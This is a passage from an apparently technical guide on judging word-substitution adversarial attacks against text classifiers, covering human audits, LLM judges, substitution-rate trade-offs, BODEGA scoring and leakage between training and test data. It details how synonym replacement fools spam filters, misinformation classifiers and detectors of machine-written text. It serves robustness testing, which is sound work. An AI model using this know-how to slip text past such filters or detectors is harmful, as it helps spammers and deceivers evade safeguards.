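Thresholds are more reliable when people have helped to set them. Morris and colleagues showed people pairs of words and asked whether swapping them would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. They used the answers to set a minimum word similarity of 0.9, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler. They then generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity, had people rate 100 texts from each, and chose 0.98 as the minimum. These settings made attacks succeed far less often. However, Chiang and Lee noticed that many of the replacements that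 passed the stricter filters were ungrammatical verb forms, which the similarity thresholds favour and LanguageTool often misses.

Chiang and Lee recommend testing each filter on deliberately bad texts before relying on it. For the film review, a tester could replace "easy" with "hard", "great" with "large" and "recommend" with "recommends". A filter that accepts all three replacements is useless for this attack set.

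### High automatic scores and a 7% pass rate

An attack entered in a 2024 contest on fooling misinformation classifiers shows how misleading automatic scores can be. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. The program uses beam search, replaces important words with substitutes generated by RoBERTa, and can also delete words. From the versions that change the classifier's output, it picks the one with the highest score on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

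In the fact-checking task, the attack fooled a hardened RoBERTa classifier almost every time. Its average meaning score was 0.84 out of 1, the highest of the four attacks compared. Human judges in the contest then read a sample of the team's altered texts and found that 7% preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. This was the lowest result of any team in the human evaluation.

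The sample came entirely from the fact-checking task, and 96% of it targeted the hardened classifier. The result may not carry over to film reviews, since changing one name or verb in a factual claim can easily change its meaning. Fazla and colleagues attribute the changed meanings mainly to RoBERTa's proposals, which only had to fit the context. They suspect that deletions caused much of the nonsense. An attack set built from matched-sense synonyms would avoid both causes.

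The program also used BLEURT to choose its texts and then reported BLEURT scores for them. Choosing texts this way favours those that BLEURT overrates. The same bias arises whenever a search tries replacements until one passes a filter. To check the result, the tester needs human judges or a measure that the search did not use.

### Language models as judges

By 2026, researchers were using large language models to judge whether two texts meant the same thing. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, reworded questions to see whether chatbots would stop answering faithfully from a supplied document. They kept a new question only if Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judged that each version implied the other. This two-way test catches changes that a one-way test would miss. Replacing "film" with "documentary"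 in the review fails it, because every documentary is a film but not every film is a documentary.

Sharma and colleagues had two people check the judge's decisions on 150 examples. Cohen's kappa with the judge was 0.68 for one person and 0.64 for the other. If about half the pairs were equivalent, the judge and each person disagreed on roughly one pair in six. Such a judge is useful for screening a large set but too unreliable to accept or reject individual texts without human checks.

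The judge was still much stricter than a sentence encoder. Sharma and colleagues attacked two small language models with word replacements that had to pass a similarity threshold. At thresholds from 0.75 to 0.95, the attack appeared to succeed on 92% to 100% of questions, but the success rate was at most 15% after the judge removed rewordings that changed the question. At a threshold of 0.99, judging lowered the rate from 80% to 20% for one model and from 83% to 17% for the other. Judging from the percentages, each model was tested on only about 12 to 15 questions, so the rates are rough, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

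A judge's verdicts also need a measure of how much each text changed, because a program that changes nothing always preserves the meaning. Some short texts stay unchanged at low substitution rates, and counting them would raise the share of examples that appear valid. For this reason, *perturber* (Tran, 2026), which presents a toolkit for altering texts, reports edit distance beside the judge's verdicts. Edit distance is the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, usually divided by the length of the text.

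In the film review, changing "film" to "movie" takes five single-character edits in about 80 characters, a distance of 0.06. Changing "easy" to "hard" reverses the meaning but takes only three edits, a distance of 0.04. Edit distance therefore can't replace the judge, but it shows whether the judge had any real changes to assess. Tran found that similarity scores from an encoder added less because they tended to rise and fall with the judge's verdicts (a correlation of 0.57). Edit distance had a weaker correlation with the verdicts (−0.37), but still too strong to call the two measures independent.

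Tran's judge, Llama-3.3-70B, accepted 74% of the word-level changes as preserving meaning. These changes included misspellings, missing words and added spaces as well as WordNet synonyms, so 74% isn't the success rate for synonyms alone. As a control, Tran included changes meant to alter the content, such as hidden instructions, and the judge accepted only 15% of them. However, all the texts came from just six originals, and the judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which seems to be a different question.

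Newer models may well judge better than these two. A tester should still measure their agreement with people on texts from the attack set, because a judge that handles short questions well may miss a wrong word in a long review. The judge should also be a different model from the classifier under test and from the model that proposed the replacements. It should answer separate questions about meaning and label, because a single combined answer could not show that "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the label. Sharma and colleagues asked in their prompt, among other things, whether the original and altered questions have the same correct answer.

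### Auditing a sample

A tester can audit an attack set as follows:

1. Run the automatic filters, then draw at least 100 altered texts at random from each substitution rate. Leave out texts that are identical to their sources, and report how many there were.
2. Mix the altered texts with an equal number of unaltered ones from other sources. Have five people label each text without seeing the source, its label or the classifier's answer, and let them answer "can't tell".
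3. Show each altered text beside its source to five other people. Ask how far they agree that the changes preserve the meaning, and whether the changes introduced grammatical errors. Include a few pairs with obviously wrong replacements, such as "hard" for "easy", and discard the answers of people who miss them.
4. If the altered texts have to escape notice, ask a further group to guess which texts in a shuffled mix are real.
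5. Count a text as valid if at least four of the five labels match the source's label, the average rating for meaning is at least 4, and most judges found no new errors. Report the share that passes each requirement as well as the share that passes all of them.
6. Report human accuracy on the unaltered texts, the agreement among judges before any removals, and the margin of error. If 80 of 100 texts are valid, the 95% range is roughly 72% to 88%. With 320 valid texts out of 400, it narrows to between 76% and 84%.
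7. To extend the audit to the whole set, run a language model on the same sample and calculate its kappa with the majority human verdict. Use it on the remaining texts only if it agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another. Publish the model's name, the prompt and the edit distances with the results.

A random sample can miss the texts that affect the score most. Suppose the replacements reverse the sentiment of 30 reviews out of 1,000, and the classifier changes its answer on 50. If 25 of those changes correctly match the new sentiment, half of the apparent errors are right answers. A random sample of 100 would contain only about three of the reversed reviews. The tester should therefore also have people label the texts on which the answer changed, which in a search-based attack are the successful attacks, and report the result separately. If there are too many to label,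 the tester can use a random sample of them.

When many texts fail, the tester can use the log of replacements to find which words caused the failures. If "urge" keeps appearing in place of "recommend", the tester should remove "urge" from the candidate list, rebuild the set and audit a fresh sample. Deleting only the bad texts found in the first sample would leave the same mistake in the texts that nobody read.

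## Choosing a rate: attack strength against preserved meaning

A higher substitution rate gives a classifier more chances to fail, but it also leaves fewer valid texts in the attack set. The loss of valid texts can quickly outweigh the extra failures.

Suppose each replacement keeps the meaning of the text with probability 0.95, independently of the others. A text with k replacements then keeps its meaning with probability 0.95ᵏ. For the film review, that is 81% with four replacements and 66% with all eight. The next table applies the formula to a 100-word text, so the number of replacements equals the percentage of words replaced. The raw success rates (the share of texts on which the classifier's answer changes) are hypothetical.

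| Words replaced | Texts that keep their meaning | Raw success rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 20% | 15% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 21% |
| 20 | 36% | 55% | 20% |
| 50 | 8% | 80% | 6% |

The product is a rough estimate of the share of texts that keep their meaning and fool the classifier. It peaks at 10 replacements. Going from 20 to 50 replacements raises the raw success rate by 25 points but lowers the product from 20% to 6%.

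Where the peak falls depends on the quality of the candidate lists. If each replacement were safe with probability 0.98, the product would peak at 37% with 20 replacements. If the probability were 0.90, the product would be about 12% at both 5 and 10 replacements and lower after that. The tester can therefore use a higher rate after removing bad candidates.

Text length matters too, because the formula depends on the number of replacements, not their percentage. Replacing 10% of all words means about two replacements in the film review and 32 in a 325-word review. If each replacement has a 0.95 chance of preserving the meaning, the short review has a 90% chance of keeping its meaning and the long one has a 19% chance. A low percentage can therefore still mean many replacements in a long text. The attack by Fazla and colleagues changed an average of 4.8% of the words in a collection of news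 articles averaging 314 words, or about 15 replacements per article.

The formula also gives a starting limit on the number of replacements per text. If p is the chance that one replacement preserves meaning, and the tester wants at least a share s of the texts to keep their meaning, the limit is ln s / ln p, rounded down. For s = 0.80 and p = 0.95, the limit is four words. Raising p to 0.99 raises the limit to 22.

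Real replacements are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the share of texts that survive. Several slightly odd words may together make a text unreadable even if each would pass alone. Bad replacements may also cluster in certain texts, leaving more of the others intact. If replacements were always safe in half the texts and safe with probability 0.90 in the other half, the average would still be 0.95, but 56% of texts would survive 20 replacements instead of 36%. The formula is useful for planning, but measuring the actual share requires people to judge a sample.

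### Why the product overstates valid failures

Multiplying the two percentages assumes that a substitution is equally likely to change the classifier's answer whether or not it changes the text's meaning. In practice, a change in meaning often makes a different answer correct, as when a program replaces "great" with "awful" in the film review.

Of 100 texts with 10 replacements each, about 60 keep their meaning, and the classifier's answer changes on 35. Multiplying the two rates gives 21 texts that keep their meaning but get a different answer. But if the answer is twice as likely to change when the meaning is lost, it changes on 15 of the 60 and 20 of the other 40. The share of valid failures is then 15%, not 21%. The same assumption gives 13% at 5 replacements, 12% at 20 and 3% at 50.

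All 35 changes could fall among the 40 texts that lost their meaning, in which case there would be no valid failures. The guaranteed minimum share of valid failures is the raw success rate minus the share of invalid texts. If 95% of texts remain valid at a given substitution rate, a raw success rate of 35% guarantees that at least 30% of texts are valid failures.

A search-based attack strengthens the link between lost meaning and success because it looks for the most damaging words. Having people judge the successful texts accounts for this link. If an attack succeeds on 40% of texts and people judge that 70% of those successes preserve the meaning, the valid success rate is 0.40 × 0.70 = 28%. The two rates can be multiplied because the 70% is measured only on the successful texts.

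### TextFooler under stricter constraints

Morris and colleagues measured the trade-off by keeping TextFooler's search method and tightening its constraints. Their version, TFAdjusted, requires a similarity of at least 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, thresholds they had set with human judges. It also rejects any text in which LanguageTool finds new errors. It applies these constraints at every step of the search.

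The next table compares the two attacks on BERT classifiers. People rated from 1 to 5 how well the altered texts preserved meaning.

| Texts | TextFooler: success | TFAdjusted: success | TextFooler: meaning | TFAdjusted: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Single-sentence film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

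On IMDB, the success rate fell by 71 points, while the average rating rose from between "not sure" and "agree" to just above "agree". The Yelp texts were still rated slightly below the target of 4. On the single-sentence reviews, the share of words changed fell from 18.9% to 11.1%, although Morris and colleagues had not set a lower rate. People correctly identified real and altered sentences 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%.

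Morris and colleagues then removed one constraint at a time to see which had the largest effect. The table gives the success rate after each removal.

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | Single-sentence film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

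Without the word threshold, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than the original TextFooler, even though every altered review still had a sentence similarity of at least 0.98. This fits Chiang and Lee's finding that a few poor replacements in a long text barely change a sentence encoder's output. A tester who wants to preserve meaning should therefore start by constraining individual replacements. The grammar check had little effect on the success rate, partly because the other two constraints had already removed most of the candidate words.

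The experiment also shows why a tester should set the constraints before the search. An attack stops at the first altered text that fools the classifier, even if that text is invalid. A tester who only discarded TextFooler's invalid texts afterwards would therefore miss some valid failures that a stricter search could find.

However, TFAdjusted doesn't give the exact share of valid failures. An average rating of 4.06 can include texts well below 4, and Chiang and Lee noticed many ungrammatical verb forms among its replacements. One of its successes changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", which turned the classifier's answer from negative to positive. Most readers would still call the new sentence negative, so the classifier made a real error, but "films" is the plural of "film", not a synonym.

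### Accuracy at increasing rates

Curves from newer studies show that the same range of rates can have very different effects, depending on what the classifier relies on.

Khalid and colleagues tested Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that compares the words in a text with those a language model would likely choose. They measured AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random machine-written text above a random human one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. As the limit on WordNet replacements rose from 1% to 20% of words, AUROC fell from about 0.9 to 0.6. The lowest individual result was 0.34, so in that case the detector usually ranked the human text as more machine-like.

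The choice of synonym also had a large effect. When Khalid and colleagues used the synonyms whose word vectors were closest to the original word's, the average AUROC stayed above 0.95. With the most distant synonyms, it fell below 0.75. Two attack sets with the same substitution rate can therefore differ greatly in strength if they use different synonyms from the same candidate lists.

Some of these replacements must have damaged the texts. Khalid and colleagues give "gondola" and "elevator car" among the synonyms for "car", and a ceiling of 20% allows about 30 replacements in a text of average length. If each replacement independently had a 95% chance of preserving the meaning, only 21% of texts with 30 replacements would keep their meaning. But a machine-written text is still machine-written after a program replaces some of its words, so its label remains correct even if its meaning changes.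 The practical limit on the rate is therefore how much damage someone trying to pass off the text as human-written would accept.

In *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis*, the curve is much flatter. The system in that study uses a hidden mark to sort texts into human-written, machine-edited and machine-written. The language model leaves this mark by favouring a preselected half of its vocabulary for each kind of task. Even a substitution rate of 100% is a fairly mild test of this system. Replacing all eligible words lowered accuracy by less than about 0.06 for GPT-2 texts and 0.14 for Llama 3 texts, probably because many synonyms also belong to the favoured half, while function words and punctuation keep their marks.

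Ming and colleagues replaced 30%, 50% and 100% of the selected terms in medical articles. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the classifier finds. F1 fell further as the rate rose, and replacing a disease or drug with a different one lowered it more than using a synonym.

The study compared four versions of the classifier, three of them trained to depend less on medical topics. Their curves partly overlapped when 30% of the terms were replaced by synonyms. The differences were clearer at 50% and 100%, where the original version lost more performance than the versions trained partly on texts with the medical terms masked. If Ming and colleagues had stopped at 30%, they could easily have concluded that the training made no difference.

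The harshest test replaced every selected term with a different concept and then deleted, inserted or swapped words at random. F1 fell from 0.668 to 0.573, and the classifier missed 25.4% of the labels it had previously predicted correctly. F1 fell by 0.192 for randomised controlled trials in humans, but only slightly for cohort studies.

Ming and colleagues acknowledge that the random edits can make sentences hard to read, but they assume that the correct labels still apply. That is doubtful for some articles, because a phrase such as "a 45-year-old man" suggests a report on a single patient, and changing it can remove real evidence for the label. The 25.4% is therefore better read as the effect of severely damaging the text than as a failure rate under synonym substitution.

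### Changing a single word

At the lowest rate, an attack changes one word. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, noticed that many published attacks succeed this way. In their tests, TextFooler fooled a BERT classifier on 65.2% of AG News stories, and 17.0% of those successes replaced only one word. On single-sentence film reviews, the figures were 72.4% and 49.2%. One replacement was therefore enough on about 11% of all the news stories and 36% of all the film reviews.

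Xu and colleagues built an attack that changes exactly one word per text. For each word w in the classifier's vocabulary, they defined its flip capability κ(w) as the share of correctly classified texts in which replacing one word with w can cause a misclassification. If substituting "online" for one word can change the classification of 300 out of 1,000 correctly classified stories, κ("online") is 0.30. The classifier's robustness ρ is 1 minus the average κ over the whole vocabulary.

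For BERT, ρ was 0.909 on AG News and 0.838 on the film reviews. An average vocabulary word could change BERT's classification of about 9% of news stories and 16% of reviews. The word can change the text's meaning by any amount, so these figures measure sensitivity to arbitrary words rather than to synonyms.

The attack takes the 50 words with the highest flip capability and tries them in different positions. It then picks a version that fools the classifier and scores well on fluency and similarity to the source. It succeeded on 82.7% of news stories and 93.5% of film reviews. The stories averaged 43 words and the reviews 32, so changing one word alters about 2% of an average story and 3% of an average review.

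Human raters judged that 87% of the altered news stories and 93% of the altered reviews kept their original label. Because the raters judged successful attacks, these shares can be multiplied by the attack success rates, which shows that the classifier failed on altered text that kept its label for about 72% of the stories and 87% of the reviews. The average similarity ratings were 3.47 out of 5 for stories and 4.02 for reviews. The label often survived when the meaning had changed, because a story can gain a false detail and still be a business story.

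Limiting the number of replaced words doesn't make an attack mild if the program can use any word as a replacement. One unrelated word chosen for its effect on the classifier can do more harm than several synonyms chosen at random. Readers can judge a test's strength from its substitution rate only if the report also states where the candidate replacements came from and how the program chose among them.

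### The dispute over BERT's robustness

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?* and reported that it preserved meaning, grammar and the labels people would assign. Hauser and colleagues disagree, arguing that most successful attacks on BERT depend on bad replacements.

Hauser and colleagues collected replacements from four attacks on news stories and short Yelp reviews. People saw each replacement in an 11-word stretch of text and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that it preserved the meaning. The researchers counted a replacement as valid if its average rating was above about 5 ("somewhat agree"), and an attack as valid only if all its replacements were valid.

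To get from single replacements to whole attacks, they used the arithmetic from the start of this section, weighted by how many words each attack changes:

P(valid attack) ≈ Σᵢ P(i replacements) × pⁱ,

where p is the share of valid replacements. For TextFooler, p was 0.24. An attack with one replacement then has a 24% chance of being valid, while one with three has a 1.4% chance.

| Attack | Source of replacements | Valid replacements | Estimated valid attacks |
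|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | BERT | 3% | about 1% |

Context mattered most for PWWS, whose average rating fell from 3.83 when people saw only the two words to 2.70 when they also saw the surrounding text. One would expect this drop from an attack that often picks a synonym for the wrong sense.

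These estimates are rough because each p comes from 100 replacements. For TextFooler, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 33%. Hauser and colleagues think their formula overestimates validity, partly because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes. But bad replacements may also cluster in certain texts, which would make the formula underestimate it. Neither problem seems large enough to make most of the attacks valid by this standard.

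Their other evidence comes from adding one constraint, a minimum word-vector similarity of 0.5. On AG News, it reduced the success rate of PWWS from 65.0% to 16.4% and that of BERT-Attack from 79.4% to 20.7%. On the Yelp reviews, it reduced the success rate of PWWS from 92.2% to 33.3%, which is still not negligible, and a threshold of 0.5 still admits many bad replacements.

Hauser and colleagues also object to the thresholds in TFAdjusted. People accepted some replacements with similarity scores below 0.9 and 0.98, so an attack with those thresholds misses some valid failures. TFAdjusted's success rates of 5% to 14% could therefore be too low, even though they include some invalid successes.

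The disagreement is largely about what an altered text has to preserve. Hauser and colleagues require every replacement to preserve the meaning, and by that standard BERT is much less vulnerable than the published success rates suggest. Far more attacks count as valid if the text only has to keep its label. Xu and colleagues' raters accepted most single-word attacks on that basis, and in the study by Mozes and colleagues, 93% of the film reviews altered by TextFooler kept the right sentiment.

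Some real attackers would accept the looser standard. A spammer can tolerate clumsy wording as long as the recipient understands the offer and can follow the link. Someone spreading false news has less freedom, because a story full of strange words would not be convincing. So BERT may be fairly robust to careful synonym substitution and still be a poor defence against spammers.

The same uncertainty applies to large language models used as classifiers. The label-only attack LBA fooled GPT-4o on 71.7% of short film reviews, but it changed about a fifth of the words, or four in a 20-word review. If each change had a 0.95 probability of preserving meaning, about 81% of the altered reviews would keep their meaning. At 0.24, the figure for TextFooler, fewer than 1% would. Testers can't tell from the success rate alone whether a classifier is fragile or mostly reacts to damaged texts, so they need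 to measure validity for newer models as they do for BERT.

### Combining success and similarity in the BODEGA score

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, avoid choosing a similarity threshold. They argue that no threshold guarantees a correct label, especially in a task as subtle as judging credibility. Their testing framework, BODEGA, gives each altered text a score between 0 and 1:

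BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity.

Confusion is 1 if the classifier's answer changes and 0 otherwise. For semantic similarity, the program pairs each sentence of the altered text with the closest sentence in the source, scores each pair with BLEURT, and averages the results. Character similarity is calculated from edit distance. The score for an attack is the average over all texts, and a high score means a strong attack and therefore a weak classifier.

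Suppose replacing "film" with "movie" changes the classifier's answer on the film review. The edit distance is about 0.06, so the character similarity is about 0.94. If BLEURT gave the pair 0.95, the text would score 1 × 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.89. If the answer didn't change, the score would be 0.

BODEGA partly avoids the error of multiplying two overall percentages because it multiplies the component scores for each text before averaging. A substitution that changes the classifier's prediction by reversing the text's meaning should get a low semantic score and add little to the average, but only if BLEURT detects the reversal.

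Equal scores can also come from different kinds of attack. When Fazla and colleagues tested an LSTM that detects COVID-19 misinformation, their attack and OpenFact both scored 0.72. Their attack fooled the classifier on 99% of texts with a semantic score of 0.78, while OpenFact fooled it on 91% with a semantic score of 0.83. A tester who wants the most failures would prefer Fazla and colleagues' attack, while one who cares more about preserving meaning might prefer OpenFact.

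An attack can also score high when few of its texts keep their meaning. On the fact-checking task, Fazla and colleagues' attack scored 0.82 against the hardened RoBERTa classifier, the best result of the four attacks compared. Human judges reviewed a set of texts drawn almost entirely from this setting and found that only 7% preserved their meaning. In one nonsensical text, the attack changed "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" to "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants".

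Averaging sentence scores hides a change of meaning in one sentence of a long text. If one sentence in a 20-sentence article has its meaning reversed and scores 0.3 on BLEURT while the others score 1, the semantic score is still 0.965. Character similarity has a different bias, since it rates "films" as a better replacement for "film" than "movie" is. This measure makes more sense for attacks that use misspellings, where a small edit is less noticeable.

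*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) applies BODEGA to older classifiers, BERT and an LSTM, and to newer ones built from Google's Gemma language models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. For any classifier, the report should give the three parts of the score separately, along with the substitution rate and the human judgments.

### A rule for choosing the rate

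The rate that produces the most valid failures is usually not the best one for a fixed-rate set. In the opening example, the product peaked at 10 replacements, but 40% of the texts at that rate had lost their meaning. A tester can use such a set if they plan to check every failure by hand, but they need a much larger share of valid texts to report accuracy on the whole set.

A safer rule is to use the highest rate at which enough texts are still valid:

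1. Decide what the altered texts must keep. A test of ordinary rewording requires the same meaning, the same label and natural wording. A test of spam filters may only require the same label and a message that people can understand.
2. Set the minimum share of valid texts before running the classifier, for example 80% or 90%. Otherwise it is tempting to choose the rate that gives the most striking result.
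3. Build a nested series, for example at 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of eligible words, and audit a sample at each rate.
4. Choose the highest rate at which the valid share meets the minimum even at the lower end of its margin of error.
5. If no useful rate passes, improve the candidate lists. Raising the safety of each replacement from 0.95 to 0.99 would raise the share of texts that survive 20 replacements from 36% to 82%.
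6. Run the classifier at every rate in the series and report the whole curve, with the share of valid texts beside each result.

Suppose the tester wants at least 80% of texts to be valid, and judges accept 97, 92, 81 and 48 of the 100 texts as valid at the four rates. The 20% rate seems to pass with 81, but its 95% range runs from about 72% to 87%. The tester can either have more texts judged or choose the 10% rate, where the range is about 85% to 96%.

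The valid share also determines how large an effect the test can establish. At the 10% rate, about 8% of the altered texts are invalid. If the classifier's answer changes on 20% of the texts, at least about 12% of the texts are valid failures. If it changes on only 5%, invalid texts could account for every change, and people would have to check those texts before the tester could count any of the changes as classifier errors.

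For a search-based attack, the tester sets a ceiling instead of an exact rate and has people judge the successful texts at each ceiling.

The report can justify the choice briefly: "We replaced 10% of eligible words. Judges accepted 92 of 100 texts at this rate. At 20% they accepted 81 of 100, which was too few to meet the 80% minimum we had set after allowing for sampling error."

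## Keeping the attack set out of training

In adversarial training, developers add altered texts to the training data with the original texts' labels, hoping that the classifier will learn to ignore the changed words. A classifier trained this way needs to be tested on examples it hasn't seen in any form. Otherwise, a high score may only show that it has memorized particular texts, word pairs or quirks of the attack program.

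A test can leak if the training data contain the original texts, even if they contain no altered ones. Suppose the training data contain the film review and the test contains "I highly commend this movie; the acting is excellent and the plot is simple to follow." Twelve of the sixteen words are unchanged, so a classifier that has memorised the review may label the altered version correctly from those words, even if it handles the synonyms badly. Leakage can also make a classifier look worse than it is. If it has memorised only the exact wording, it does unusually well on the source text and loses that advantage when the words change, so the fall in accuracy exaggerates its sensitivity to synonyms.

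### How a test leaks

| What training and test share | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A source text in training, its altered version in the test | Split the source texts before altering any of them |
| Word pairs, such as "film" and "movie" | Reserve some words for the test, or score familiar and new pairs separately |
| The thesaurus | Reserve a second source of synonyms for the test |
| The attack program | Reserve a method that searches differently |
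| Attacked test texts used for tuning or for setting a threshold | Tune on separate texts and set thresholds on separate unaltered ones |
| Public test texts in a language model's pretraining data | Use new source texts and keep the attack set private |

Splitting a collection text by text almost guarantees the first leak. Suppose each source text has four altered versions, and each of the five texts is independently assigned to training with a probability of 80%. For any text in the test set, the chance that the other four are also there is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so more than 99% of test texts have at least one related text in training.

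Near-duplicates cause the same problem. Spammers send one message many times with a different link or name, so two source texts may be nearly identical. Comparing sentence encodings can find such pairs. Salman and colleagues used this method to compare 913 fraudulent messages from a newer collection with the spam in their own data, and 14.9% had a match with a similarity above 0.8. The same comparison between the training and test sets would show which messages to group together.

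Salman and colleagues also give two conflicting sources for the messages they used in adversarial training. In one passage they describe taking them from a tenth of the spam in the test set, and in a later passage from the training set. If the first description is correct, about 30 of the 300 spam messages in the attack test would also have had altered versions in training, which would be a leak. For their experiment on unfamiliar attacks, they state that every attacked training message came from the training set.

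An attack program leaves traces in the text it alters, such as "a excellent film" where it replaced "great" without correcting the article. If the developer alters only favourable reviews, the classifier can learn that "a excellent" indicates a favourable review, and it will then do well on a test set made the same way. Altering texts from every category prevents this. Salman and colleagues altered only spam, both for training and for testing, so their classifier could have gained accuracy by treating any sign of tampering as spam. A test with altered legitimate messages would have shown whether it did.

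Tuning leaks information more slowly. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings on the same 500 attacked test texts, and every setting has a true accuracy of 70%. If their errors were unrelated, the best of the 20 would score about 74% by luck. Different settings usually get many of the same texts wrong, which makes the bias smaller, but it still favours the classifier that had the most attempts.

Leakage through pretraining is the hardest to prevent. A large language model may have been trained on a public review collection, its labels and published attack sets before the tester queries it, and its developer may not disclose the training data. The tester can write new source texts or collect texts published after the model's training cutoff, then alter them using a private random seed. The tester should also keep the finished attack set private. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* used machine-written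 test texts that had never been publicly released. The tester can also compare the model's scores on an old public set and a new private one. A much higher score on the public set suggests leakage, although the new texts may simply be harder.

### Why synonym clusters are hard to separate

To make sure that the test contains only new word pairs, a tester might try to divide the thesaurus into unconnected parts, one for training and one for testing. Two words are linked if they share a synonym set, and a cluster consists of all the words that can be reached from one another through these links.

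Words with several senses join unrelated clusters. In WordNet, "film" shares a synonym set with "picture", "picture" shares another with "impression" (in the sense of a mental image), and "impression" shares a third with "belief". "Film" and "belief" therefore belong to the same cluster, although neither is a reasonable substitute for the other. Chains like this connect much of everyday vocabulary. A tester who puts the resulting large cluster on one side of the split has few ordinary words left for the other.

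Separating the senses first breaks the chains, since each synonym set becomes its own cluster. But the classifier still gets the same spelling for every sense of a word. Training it on "picture" as a replacement for "film" therefore also exposes it to "picture" as a replacement in other senses, such as an impression.

Dividing the words at random is cruder but works better. The program assigns each word to the training half or the test half, and allows a substitution only if both words are in the same half. With equal halves, about a quarter of the word pairs remain for training and a quarter for testing, and the rest are lost. A test word with four candidates keeps two on average, and a word with only one candidate has an even chance of losing it and becoming ineligible. Because this reduces the number of eligible words, the tester should divide the words before setting the substitution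 rate.

If this leaves too few substitutions, the tester can allow overlap and score texts in which every word pair also occurred in training separately from texts in which none did. Either way, the restriction applies only to substitutions. All the words should still appear in unaltered training texts, because a classifier trained without "flick" has had no chance to learn what it means.

### Splitting first and altering afterwards

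The following procedure closes the routes that a tester can control:

1. Group duplicates and near-duplicates, and treat each group as one source.
2. Divide the sources into training, tuning, calibration and test sets, keeping the mix of categories and subjects similar in each. The calibration set is for thresholds.
3. Choose a thesaurus and an attack method that only the test will use. Choose some familiar ones as well, so that the test can measure both.
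4. Generate the altered texts separately within each set, altering texts from every category.
5. Keep all versions of a source together, including in any further division of the training or tuning data. If people write the attacks, keep each writer's texts together too.
6. Train the classifier and choose its settings without consulting the test set. Set any threshold on the unaltered calibration texts, then freeze everything.
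7. Before the final run, have a program check that no source identifier occurs in two sets, and count the word pairs that training and test share.

Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) used a source-level split of this kind in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, where "contamination" means edits to machine-written text, not leakage between training and test. They used RAID, the benchmark whose synonym attack an earlier section described. For each human text, they selected one machine-written counterpart and its eleven attacked versions, and they kept all 13 texts together when splitting the data.

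After setting aside 500 sources used in pilot experiments, they had 12,871 groups containing 167,323 texts. They split each kind of writing, such as news or recipes, separately, assigning a total of 5,148 groups to tuning, 2,574 to calibration and 5,149 to testing. When they divided the tuning set into five parts to compare settings, they again kept each group whole.

Their thresholds depend only on human texts from the calibration set. Let m be the number of these texts and α the share of human texts that the detector may wrongly flag. The program sorts the m scores in ascending order, calculates k = ⌊αm⌋, and uses the score at position m − k as the threshold. The detector flags a text only if its score is above the threshold. With 500 texts and a target of 5%, k is 25 and the threshold is the 475th score, so at most 25 calibration texts can exceed it.

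The error rate on new texts will be close to the target but rarely equal to it. In another experiment, on Wikipedia passages and continuations by the language model Qwen 2.5 32B, the detector Binoculars wrongly flagged 2.9% of the human test texts. A modified version, which limited how much any single word could affect the score, wrongly flagged 6.7%. The modified version also caught more of the unaltered machine texts, 64.7% against 55.1%, but some of that gain probably came from its looser threshold. Adjusting the thresholds after seeing the test results would hide the difference and rely on information that wouldn't be available in real use.

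Li and colleagues limit each word's score, which they call clipping, and they had to tune the limit. On RAID, they tuned it separately for each attack and tested it on new texts with the same attack. When capitalisation was changed, a detector that uses each word's rank in a language model's predictions caught 53.4% of machine texts with clipping, up from 22.0%. The gain doesn't come from remembered texts, because no source text appeared in both the tuning and test sets, but it depends on knowing the attack. Li and colleagues also tuned limits for different amounts of change, but measuring the change requires the unaltered text, which isn't available for an unfamiliar document. They leave unseen kinds of change to later work.

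### New texts from a known attack

A test is easiest for a trained classifier when the source texts are new but the attack program was also used in training. The contest in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* came close to this. Its test set held 200 human texts from each of eight kinds of writing, plus all the machine texts based on them, and the organisers checked that none overlapped with the training data. Entrants could use the code for all eleven attacks to make as much training material as they liked.

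All entries and the organisers' own comparison detectors caught an average of 61.3% of machine texts after synonym substitution, compared with 69.5% when the texts were unaltered. But these averages hide a sharp divide. The next table shows the share of machine texts each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts.

| Detector | How it works | Unaltered | After synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
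| Leidos, version 1.0.3 | Trained classifier | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| Pangram | Trained on many collections, then on its worst errors in RAID's training data | 99.3% | 96.2% |
| USTC-BUPT, larger model | Trained on RAID, with synonyms also substituted in human texts | 98.1% | 97.4% |
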